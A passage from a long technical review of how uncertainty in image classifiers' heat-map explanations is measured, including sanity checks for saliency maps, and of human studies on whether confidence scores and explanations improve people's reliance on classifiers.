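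| Continuity | Change the input slightly and compare the maps |
| Compactness | Compute the map's entropy, which is low when a few features dominate |
| Conveyance | Disturb a feature and check whether it rises in the ranking; compare the map with a mathematical approximation (two measures) |

They applied the measures to a CNN trained on MNIST and to a small network that predicted the quality of wines from 11 measurements. All the maps used the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the results do not show how well row sums would work. The members were runs with Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of values.

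On the wine data, gradient-based methods and a related technique called layer-wise relevance propagation were far more consistent than methods that sample random changes to the input. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation, the feature rankings from the gradient-based methods had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the original, compared with 0.01 to 0.13 for the two sampling methods. They had expected this, because sampling breaks the assumptions behind the covariance method. They did not repeat the comparison on images, where pure sampling methods would have taken too much computation.

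All the methods tested on MNIST had almost perfect consistency, but a consistent map can still be wrong. When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, those patches should have moved up in the ranking of uncertain regions, but with every method they moved down on average. Either the maps missed a new source of uncertainty or inverting patches is a poor test for such images, and the experiment does not show which.

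Removing features has a similar weakness. Suppose a map highlights a bird's beak as a source of uncertainty, and blurring the beak makes the classifier less sure. The map may be wrong, or it may be right but the blurring added new uncertainty because the training set contained no birds without beaks. On MNIST, the methods hardly agreed on which images had good maps by this test (rank correlation 0.04), but they agreed much more on the wine data (0.82).

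The two measures of conveyance were also nearly unrelated. For the maps of the wine data, their correlation stayed between −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of the same property and that researchers should report several. But one of them may not measure conveyance at all. Until a test can be checked against images with a known source of uncertainty, a developer could make such images herself, for example by covering one wing in otherwise clear photographs, and check whether the map highlights the covered wing.

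### Five medical experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues tested egRUE's explanations with five medical experts, who looked at nine images of blood cells. The classifier was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts first saw the image, the predicted label and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the label. They then saw the explanation and said whether their confidence in the prediction had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

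With only the uncertainty score, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Half of those responses were for images with misleadingly low scores. Wang and colleagues report that after the experts saw the explanations, their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty.

The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of these 15 responses, the experts became more confident in the wrong label. They explained that the highlighted regions matched their own sources of doubt. Wang and colleagues describe this result more favourably than the numbers justify. A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis is worse off, even if the map identified the right part of the cell.

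A study with five experts and nine images can settle very little. If the 30 responses were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of agreement with wrong predictions would be about 25 to 58 per cent. But each expert gave six of the responses, so they were not independent and the true interval is probably wider. The experts reported changes in their confidence but did not give a second diagnosis, so we cannot tell how many of the 12 mistaken agreements the explanations would have corrected.

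The study also had no control group. All the experts saw the score first and the explanation second, and a second look at the cell might have changed their confidence even without a map. A larger study could separate these effects by randomly assigning experts to see the score alone, the score with a real map, or the score with a map from a different image.

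## How certain is the heat map itself?

Retraining a blood-cell classifier from different random weights could change its heat maps even if every predicted label stayed the same. Uncertainty about an explanation is therefore separate from uncertainty about a label. Researchers can measure an explanation's uncertainty by comparing many maps of the same image. But maps that agree with one another may still not be faithful, meaning that they don't show what the network used.

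### A firm label with an uncertain map

In the earlier example of the head and the wing, the explanation was uncertain even though the prediction was certain, because the ensemble members differed in how much weight they gave each part.

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) show a similar disagreement in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, using a photograph that a CNN labelled "castle". They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The standard map gave positive relevance to the castle, but also to a lamppost and a car.

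They then left dropout on and computed the map many times. The castle's relevance was still positive at the 5th percentile of the values. The lamppost's relevance was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, so it supported the label in some runs and counted against it in others.

### Why maps of the same image differ

Retraining is one source of variation. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared two independently trained InceptionV3 networks and found considerable differences between their heat maps with every method tested. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues trained 100 small CNNs from different starting weights on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, then took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 relevance values at each pixel. When pixels were ranked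 by their 95th percentile, a random digit pixel ranked above a random background pixel 88 per cent of the time. When they were ranked by their 5th percentile, this happened only 16 per cent of the time. Digit pixels thus tended to have higher 95th percentiles and lower 5th percentiles than background pixels, so the heat maps varied most at the pixels that mattered for classification.

Some methods also use random sampling. LIME, for example, makes random variations of an image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, so a second run can give a different map. Sampling methods were very inconsistent in the wine tests by Schiller and colleagues. However, those tests concerned explanations of uncertainty, and ordinary heat maps of photographs may vary less.

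Many methods compare the image with a baseline that stands for "no information", often a black picture, and the choice of baseline can change the heat map. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the image. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, a pixel with brightness $x$, weight $w$ and baseline $x'$ gets the value $w(x-x')$. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of −2 therefore gets −0.2 with a black baseline (0) and +1.8 with a white one (1), so changing the baseline turns the pixel from evidence against the label into evidence for it.

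Different methods can disagree widely too. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) used heat maps to choose which parts of animal photographs to keep, aiming for a ResNet-50 to give the same label 95 per cent of the time. On average, they had to keep 24 per cent of the image with FastSHAP and 95 per cent with KernelSHAP. Both methods estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

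Small changes to the image often alter the heat map less. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), maps made before and after adding slight noise had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.98 for most networks, but only 0.59 for one foundation model.

### Showing the mean beside the spread

The usual remedy is to compute many maps and summarise them:

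1. Train an ensemble, or leave dropout on in a single network.
2. Choose one label and compute its heat map for every member or run. If each map explained its own member's prediction, some might explain "sparrow" and others "finch".
3. For each pixel $i$, compute the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its values over all the maps. The square of $\sigma_i$ is the pixel's diagonal entry in the covariance matrix of Bley and colleagues.
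4. Show the two as separate maps, or combine them in the coefficient of variation, $\sigma_i/\mu_i$.

Four maps of a bird photograph could give these values:

| Region | Values in the four maps | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Leaf | 0, 8, −2, 6 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Sky | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

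The beak is reliably important, while the leaf's importance depends on the run. The sky has the highest coefficient of variation only because its mean importance is close to zero. A bright area on a map of this coefficient can therefore mean that its importance varies between networks or that the area hardly matters, and a reader needs the mean map to tell which.

For plain gradients, the mean map is also the exact explanation of the averaged prediction, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Bykov and colleagues show that this also holds for integrated gradients and the basic form of LRP in networks with ReLU. It does not hold for Grad-CAM, which applies ReLU to each map before the maps are averaged. If a cell has a value of −4 in one network and 4 in another, the average without ReLU is 0, but ReLU turns the −4 into 0, so the average of the finished maps is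 2. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) averages finished Grad-CAM maps from nine networks that read chest X-rays, and describes the result as more reliable than a single map. Averaging reduces differences between networks, but it cannot remove an error that all nine share.

A mean map can also hide distinct strategies. If half the networks recognise a sparrow by its head and half by its wing, the mean map highlights both parts moderately, although no network uses both. Bykov and colleagues looked for such groups by running a network with dropout repeatedly on a single picture of trousers. They clustered the resulting maps and found seven patterns. But dropout runs all come from one trained network, so they may not show how much a retrained network would differ.

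*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats these summaries as descriptions of one "explanation distribution" and adds sets of features on which the maps agree. In tests on electrical signals, the mean map from an ensemble matched the known disturbances better than the map from a single network, but the result still needs checking on images.

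### Keeping only what most maps share

A reader who wants a cautious map can look at low percentiles instead of the mean. Bykov and colleagues call the map of 5th percentiles the intersection and the map of 95th percentiles the union. A pixel that is positive in the intersection was positive in about 95 per cent of the maps. On a photograph of a tiger cat, the intersection highlighted only the eyes and nose. The standard map covered nearly the whole cat except its whiskers, which the union added.

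In the digit experiment, the digits were the only correct evidence. In the ensemble's intersection map, over 99.9 per cent of the positive relevance fell on the digit, compared with 94 per cent in the mean map and 77 per cent in the union. But with the Laplace approximation, which draws random weights around those of one trained network, the share was only 78 per cent for the intersection and 85 per cent for the mean. The intersection's scores varied so much between images that about a fifth of them may have been zero, perhaps because no positive pixels were left.

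The best percentile depends on the purpose. Bykov and colleagues measured how well the maps for slides of lung tissue separated the areas pathologists had marked as cancerous from the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, and was 0.66 for the mean map. They suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low ones for pointing a pathologist to the most certain areas.

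### Low spread on small photographs

*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) compares two heat-map methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU. The paper combines each method with four ways of producing varied predictions, including ensembles and dropout. In the examples it shows, guided backpropagation had the lower spread, and the paper concludes that guided backpropagation's explanations are highly confident.

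They also removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the score of the predicted class, which should fall quickly if the map is good. They then restored pixels to a noisy image in the same order, which should raise the score quickly. For CIFAR-10 trucks with dropout, guided backpropagation did better at removal (0.29 against 0.38, where lower is better), and integrated gradients did better at restoration (0.75 against 0.69, where higher is better). Low spread did not make one method clearly better.

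Ordering the pixels by spread instead of by mean hardly changed the results for guided backpropagation on trucks (0.29 and 0.70). The pixels with the highest spread were probably mostly the same ones as those with the highest mean. If so, hiding every pixel with a large spread would also hide much of the evidence for the label.

### Ten maps of a brain tumour

*Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (Roddan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for surgeons who examine brain tumours through a microscope probe. The method runs each image through a CNN ten times with dropout and computes a heat map each time, which gives ten values per pixel. The surgeon sees the mean map next to a "risk" map, which shows the coefficient of variation at each pixel.

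They evaluated the mean maps with ADCC, a score out of 100. A map scores higher if it is compact, if the network's confidence stays high when only the highlighted pixels remain, and if the map changes little when recomputed from those pixels.

| Network and images | Heat-map method | Single map | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, tumours | Grad-CAM | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-18, tumours | Recipro-CAM | 66.5 | 75.9 |
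| ResNet-18, tumours | Score-CAM | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| MobileNetV2, tumours | Grad-CAM | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Score-CAM | 74.3 | 74.3 |

Averaging helped most where the single maps were poor. It did not improve Score-CAM, which already combines many runs on masked images. With both ResNets, Score-CAM still scored higher than the averaged versions of all the other methods. The tumour images came from only 68 patients, and one of the three tumour types was represented by just six of them.

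ADCC evaluates the mean map, not the risk map. Roddan and colleagues observe that low-risk areas coincide with high-importance areas, and take this as a sign of precision. The formula itself produces part of that match, because dividing by a large mean gives a small coefficient.

### Choosing a region that keeps the label

Alkhatib and Lowry apply conformal prediction, the method behind prediction sets, to explanations. Their conformal explainer turns a heat map into a region that should be enough for the classifier to give the same label:

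1. Take a set of calibration images and compute a heat map for each.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to keep the label. Replace all other pixels with a neutral value.
3. Choose a common cut-off that about 95 per cent of these thresholds reach or exceed.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel whose heat-map value reaches the cut-off.

Nobody has to mark the correct explanation on the calibration images. Because single pixels give scattered regions, another version keeps or removes whole superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. With superpixels and FastSHAP, the results on animal photographs were:

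| Target | Share of the image kept | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14% | 84% |
| 90% | 18% | 88% |
| 95% | 24% | 93% |
| 99% | 49% | 97% |

Across six datasets, regions chosen with a 95 per cent target kept the label for between 90.5 and 97 per cent of images. The lowest figure comes from 2,733 photographs of pets, too many for chance to explain the shortfall. A likelier reason is that a region can contain enough evidence for the label but also extra pixels that change the answer. For example, the classifier might label a bird's head "sparrow" but switch to "finch" when the region also includes a leaf. The guarantee is only that the region contains enough evidence, on average, for at least 95 per cent of new images from the same source.

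The guarantee also does not show that the label is right, since the method preserves wrong predictions as well as correct ones. It does not show that the region was the network's reason for the label either, because another part of the image might also have been enough. A region covering the whole image always keeps the label, so the guarantee is informative only if the region is small.

### Stable maps can still be unfaithful

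In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

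Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the pixel values changed so much that the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero.

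This casts doubt on the low spread that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found for guided backpropagation. If a map depends mainly on the edges in the image, every member of an ensemble will produce nearly the same map, whatever it has learned. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that maps from LRP, the main method in both papers by Bykov and colleagues, also still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of the network were given random weights. Some of the agreement between Bykov and colleagues' maps may therefore come from the image too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that for every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps did change when the weights were randomised.

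Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sanity check's outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only one digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They therefore placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a CNN to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the check, as did plain gradients.

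Failing the original test is therefore not enough to rule a method out, and passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. Yona and Greenfeld recommend comparing methods on tasks where the correct map is known. CIFAR-10 photographs usually show one main object, so low spread on them could come from a good method or from one that only traces edges.

The brain tumour benchmark shows that the two checks together establish little. Its maps were mostly stable under noise and changed when the deeper layers got random weights. Yet on 165 images in which experts had outlined the tumours, at most about 10 per cent of the total intensity of maps from Grad-CAM and its variants fell inside the tumour, which covered 1.6 per cent of the image on average. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may rely on other tissue.

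A map can also be insensitive to the label. *CASE* (2025) found that most heat-map methods gave maps that did not differ significantly between classes. Even a stable map can't explain why the network chose "sparrow" over "finch" if it looks the same for both.

Even a stable and faithful map may show that a network has a bad reason for its answer. Bykov and colleagues examined a network known to recognise horses partly by a watermark that often appeared on horse photographs in its training set. The watermark stood out in the intersection map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. Developers could learn from this agreement that the fault was systematic, which would help them repair the network but would not justify trusting its answers.

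### Do unstable maps signal wrong labels?

The studies cited here have not shown that unstable heat maps identify a classifier's wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which added increasing amounts of noise to photographs of plant leaves. Epistemic uncertainty, estimated from 50 dropout runs, rose at every step, while the similarity between the clean and noisy maps fell. The rank correlation between the two was −1.0, but it was calculated from averages at each noise level. Noise could raise uncertainty and disturb the maps independently, so the result doesn't show that unstable maps distinguish wrong answers from right ones among images of equal quality.

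The spread of the maps may not always show whether a label is wrong. Networks that have all learned to recognise cats by pale fur may produce nearly identical maps for a pale dog and all mislabel it. Several networks may also recognise a sparrow correctly from different features, and so produce different maps. A direct test would rank ordinary test images by the spread of their maps and compare that ranking's AUROC for detecting wrong labels with that of plain confidence.

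## Do people use a classifier better when they see its confidence and its reasons?

A confidence score is useful only if people act on it, even if it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. In experiments, people often followed a model more when they saw that its confidence was high, but their final answers did not reliably become more accurate. The evidence for heat maps and other explanations is weaker. They can help people find a fault in a classifier, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

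### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as agreeing with a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting its answer when it is right. A study needs to count both. Suppose three people each check 100 photographs with two possible labels. The classifier labels 80 correctly, and each person alone would label 70 correctly.

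| Person | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Total agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 84% |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68% |
| C | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |

A and B agree with the classifier equally often, but A gets 16 more photographs right. B accepts 80 per cent of the classifier's answers whether they are right or wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that a person accepts and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts, then with two labels

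$$\text{final accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

A person using a classifier is more accurate than the classifier alone only if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. For example, someone who corrects 12 errors and rejects eight right answers gets four more answers right than the classifier.

C gains ten points over working alone, but the classifier would have done equally well without C. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. C's result is augmentation, and only A achieves synergy.

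Agreement also exaggerates a classifier's influence, since the person might have chosen the same label anyway. In many experiments, people therefore give an answer before they see the model's. The switch rate is how often they adopt the model's answer when it differs from their first one.

As Ma and colleagues explain, some researchers call reliance appropriate if people follow the model more when its confidence is high, whether or not its advice is right. People can meet this standard without becoming more accurate.

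### Confidence scores changed behaviour but not accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from a table of eight facts, such as age and occupation. The task did not involve images. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted 40 incomes and could then switch to the model's prediction. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

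The model's confidence was well calibrated. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50 and 100 per cent. Participants who did not see the confidence switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level. Those who saw it switched more often when it was above 80 per cent, and apparently less often when it was below 60. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

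The researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy. Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time, and the model alone 75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases difficult. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so even when a low score gave them good reason to doubt the model, their own answers were less likely to be right. When confidence was high, they seldom disagreed with the model. The researchers also told some participants the person's marital status, which the model didn't have, but this made no significant difference to how often they switched. The main comparison had 36 people on each side, so the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

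Whether people switch to the model's answer also depends on how sure they are of their own. Ma and colleagues point out that overconfident people may reject good advice and underconfident people may accept bad advice. They tried several ways to correct people's self-confidence. Prompting participants to think of the opposite answer and giving them feedback on their calibration both worked, though the first took more mental effort. In a later experiment with a model's advice, calibrating participants' self-confidence reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy but did not reduce over-reliance.

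### What happens when the scores are wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI assistant's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The assistant was scripted to be right 70 per cent of the time in all three groups of 42 people, and only its average confidence differed between groups. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more without feedback.

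A second experiment had another 126 participants. This time, they were told before the practice photographs whether the assistant was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also got feedback during practice.

| Average confidence | Switch rate, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
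| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Calibrated scores gave significantly larger gains than scores that were too high or too low. People adopted more wrong answers when the scores were overconfident and fewer right ones when the scores were underconfident. Without the warning, only about a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated scores noticed the problem.

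Participants without help averaged 65 per cent on these photographs. If the group with calibrated scores started near that level, it finished near 77 per cent, above the assistant's 70. This suggests that people and the assistant made different mistakes, unlike in the income task.

With the warning, about three quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration, but this hardly improved their accuracy. Those with the overconfident assistant adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They trusted its predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed. They could not tell from the warning which answers to reject. A developer who knows that scores are ten points too high should correct them before display instead of asking users to do it.

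*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this result. In the first task, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Neither task used images. Recalibrating the model cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but participants' trust did not change significantly, and their decisions followed the predictions about as closely as before.

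The two studies measured different things. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings. If every forecast were ten points too high and everyone became correspondingly more likely to cancel, that correlation could stay the same even though people cancelled too often. So their result does not show that miscalibration is harmless.

They did increase the correlation by adjusting the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. Prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, describes the perceived value of a stated probability $p$ as

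$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value used in the study, 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent, and 5 per cent feels like about 11. The software therefore shows more extreme numbers, such as about 90 per cent when the calibrated probability is 79 per cent. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely in both tasks, but this doesn't establish that the decisions were better. Anyone who took the displayed 90 per cent literally would also be misled.

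Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which exaggerating a model's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. Exaggeration can help when people reject too much good advice. In the city experiment, however, it led people to accept more wrong answers and reduced the overall gain.

### Clinicians reading breast scans

People with more expertise might make better use of a score. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 health professionals, about 60 per cent of them radiologists. Participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from a CNN that was 81 per cent accurate. They judged ten images at each of five stages:

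1. No help.
2. The CNN's label.
3. The label with a probability for each diagnosis.
4. The same, with the suspected tumour marked.
5. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked.

When the highest probability was below 90 per cent, participants reported less trust than when they saw no probability ($p = 0.023$), agreed less with the CNN and took longer. These reactions are sensible if low-confidence answers are more often wrong. The results give little support to the abstract's claim that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. The increase in trust was not statistically significant ($p = 0.169$).

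The evidence for over-reliance is that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high-confidence answers ($p = 0.020$). It fell by more with low-confidence answers, 8.7 points, but that drop was reported as not significant ($p = 0.675$). These figures imply that the high-confidence estimate was about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, although both came from the same analysis. For trust, the two estimates were about equally precise. Swapping the two p-values for accuracy would make those estimates almost equally precise too, so the table probably contains an error. If the p-values were swapped, the significant drop occurred with low-confidence answers, perhaps because those images were harder.

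Every participant also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Participants reported more stress when the display marked the tumour, but they saw that display later in the session. The study is reasonable evidence that low scores make clinicians more cautious, but it does not establish that high scores make them less accurate.

Other research does show that wrong advice can mislead experts. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

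### Marking the same answers against two standards

Researchers need to know when the classifier was right to decide whether people relied on it appropriately, and in medicine even experts may disagree about this. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a ResNet-18. The two sessions were in random order, 28 days apart. In the assisted session, students gave their own answer and then saw the network's label, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM map. The score and the map appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects.

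The researchers scored the answers twice, once against the labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays and once against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The main analysis left out the 23 of 50 images that the panel considered indeterminate.

| | Public labels, 50 images | Panel's labels, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 60.4% | 78.4% |
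| Students with the CNN | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| CNN alone | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| CNN's right answers accepted | 73% | 85% |
| CNN's wrong answers accepted | 52% | 35% |

(The last two rows follow from the shares of each kind of reliance in the paper.)

Help from the CNN significantly improved the students' accuracy when their answers were scored against the public labels, though they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. When the panel's labels were used instead, the main analysis found no significant gain, though two other tests found a small one, and the students with help scored slightly higher than the CNN.

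Even that advantage depends on the measure. Of the 27 clear images, 21 showed disease, so someone who always answered "disease" would score 77.8 per cent. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on diseased and healthy knees. The students with help scored 81 per cent on this measure. The CNN scored 86 per cent, with all six healthy knees and 15 of the 21 diseased ones labelled correctly.

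Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images. Judged by the public labels, the CNN's advice changed 116 answers on these images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. The CNN was trained on labels from the same collection, so students may have picked up that collection's conventions for doubtful cases from its advice. When the researchers counted all the indeterminate images as healthy, or all of them as diseased, the gain was not significant.

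Counting the indeterminate images as healthy also changed the kind of over-reliance. Every wrong answer that students accepted was a missed disease when those images were left out, but 247 of the 354 wrong answers they accepted were false alarms when the images were included.

The panel's labels are not necessarily better. Its members' independent ratings on a five-grade scale had an agreement of only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Baltay and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the correct labels. But a study can easily overestimate how much a classifier helps if it trains and tests the classifier on labels from one collection and then uses the same labels to judge the classifier's users.

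### Percentages, frequencies, words, colours and similar cases

The same confidence can be shown in many formats. These experiments usually compared showing it in one format with not showing it, so they give little guidance on which format is best.

**Percentages** are the most common way to show confidence, but they can mean different things. The knee study showed students $|2p-1|$ as a percentage, where $p$ is the CNN's probability of disease, so a probability of 0.6 appeared as 20 per cent confidence. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that students may have read a value near zero as a very low chance that the CNN was right, when it meant that the CNN gave both answers about the same probability.

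Giving a probability for every label avoids some of this confusion, but it may not improve decisions. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues in which class probabilities for ambiguous pictures of animals did not significantly help people calibrate their trust, and sometimes made them more sceptical.

**Natural frequencies** state a probability as a count, such as "8 times out of 10". Zhang and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Their message also explained that the number was how often the model is right about similar people. The message helped participants decide when to follow the model. But everyone who saw the model's confidence saw it as a frequency, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a percentage would have worked as well. Rounding to tenths also loses detail,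 since confidences of 0.76 and 0.84 both become 8 out of 10.

**Words** such as "fairly sure" are easy to read but leave people to guess the probability. Li and colleagues say future studies should test verbal descriptions and a few fixed levels of confidence as alternatives. None of the experiments described here tested words.

The city experiment showed confidence as a colour-graded bar with a pointer, next to a percentage. Participants reacted strongly to the confidence, but the bar and the number always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. In the breast study, marking areas of high and low confidence on the image did not significantly change mental effort or stress compared with showing the label alone. Colour bands would also need cut-offs. If green began at 80 per cent, a change from 79 to 81 would look more important than one from 81 to 99.

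**Similar past cases** let users compare the new image with labelled examples. Rezaeian and colleagues summarise two studies. In one, on mushroom picking, Grad-CAM maps and example images both increased trust. In the other, on sketch recognition, examples of the predicted class improved users' understanding and trust, but comparisons with other classes had no significant effect. Neither finding shows whether users became better at rejecting wrong answers.

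In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of showing doctors the output of a ResNet-34 that classifies skin lesions. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, the formats were a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions. Because these formats also differ in content, such a comparison can identify the most useful display but cannot isolate the effect of wording or layout. For example, a doctor cannot tell from a malignancy score of 0.7 which cancer to suspect, and a doctor shown similar images has to judge how close the match is.

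### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

Some researchers worry that explanations persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is right. People short of time or expertise may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Ma and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and attribute this to users not thinking carefully about the explanations.

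Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People's accuracy still improved, because the AI was so much more accurate that accepting more of its answers helped even if people couldn't tell which were right.

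However, explanations do not always increase agreement. Zhang and colleagues ran a second income experiment in which a bar chart showed how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could have inferred that the model was unsure when the bars for and against a high income nearly balanced. But they switched about as often as participants without explanations, and no more often when the model's confidence was high than when it was low. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence that the charts neither increased over-reliance nor helped.

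Other researchers argue that explanations help when they expose a fault or make an answer easy to check. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations revealed that an image classifier relied on snow to recognise huskies. In that study, as in the Grad-CAM experiment with two networks, people learned about a classifier as a whole. Ma and colleagues also describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who told users how a model performs on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions helped users recognise the model's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

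The argument about easy checking concerns individual answers. If a heat map highlights one spot on a barley kernel, an inspector can check whether that spot is pink with less work than searching the whole kernel. But a map that highlights a sparrow's head does not help someone who cannot tell a sparrow's head from a finch's. None of the experiments above varied how easy an explanation was to check, so they do not test this argument directly.

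Both views can be right, but about different explanations. An explanation can reduce over-reliance only if it looks different to the user when the classifier is wrong. A map that highlights snow looks wrong. But if the classifier mistakes a finch for a sparrow and the map highlights the bird, the map will look reasonable and may make the wrong label more convincing, as happened with some experts in the study of blood cells.

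### What the meta-analyses add

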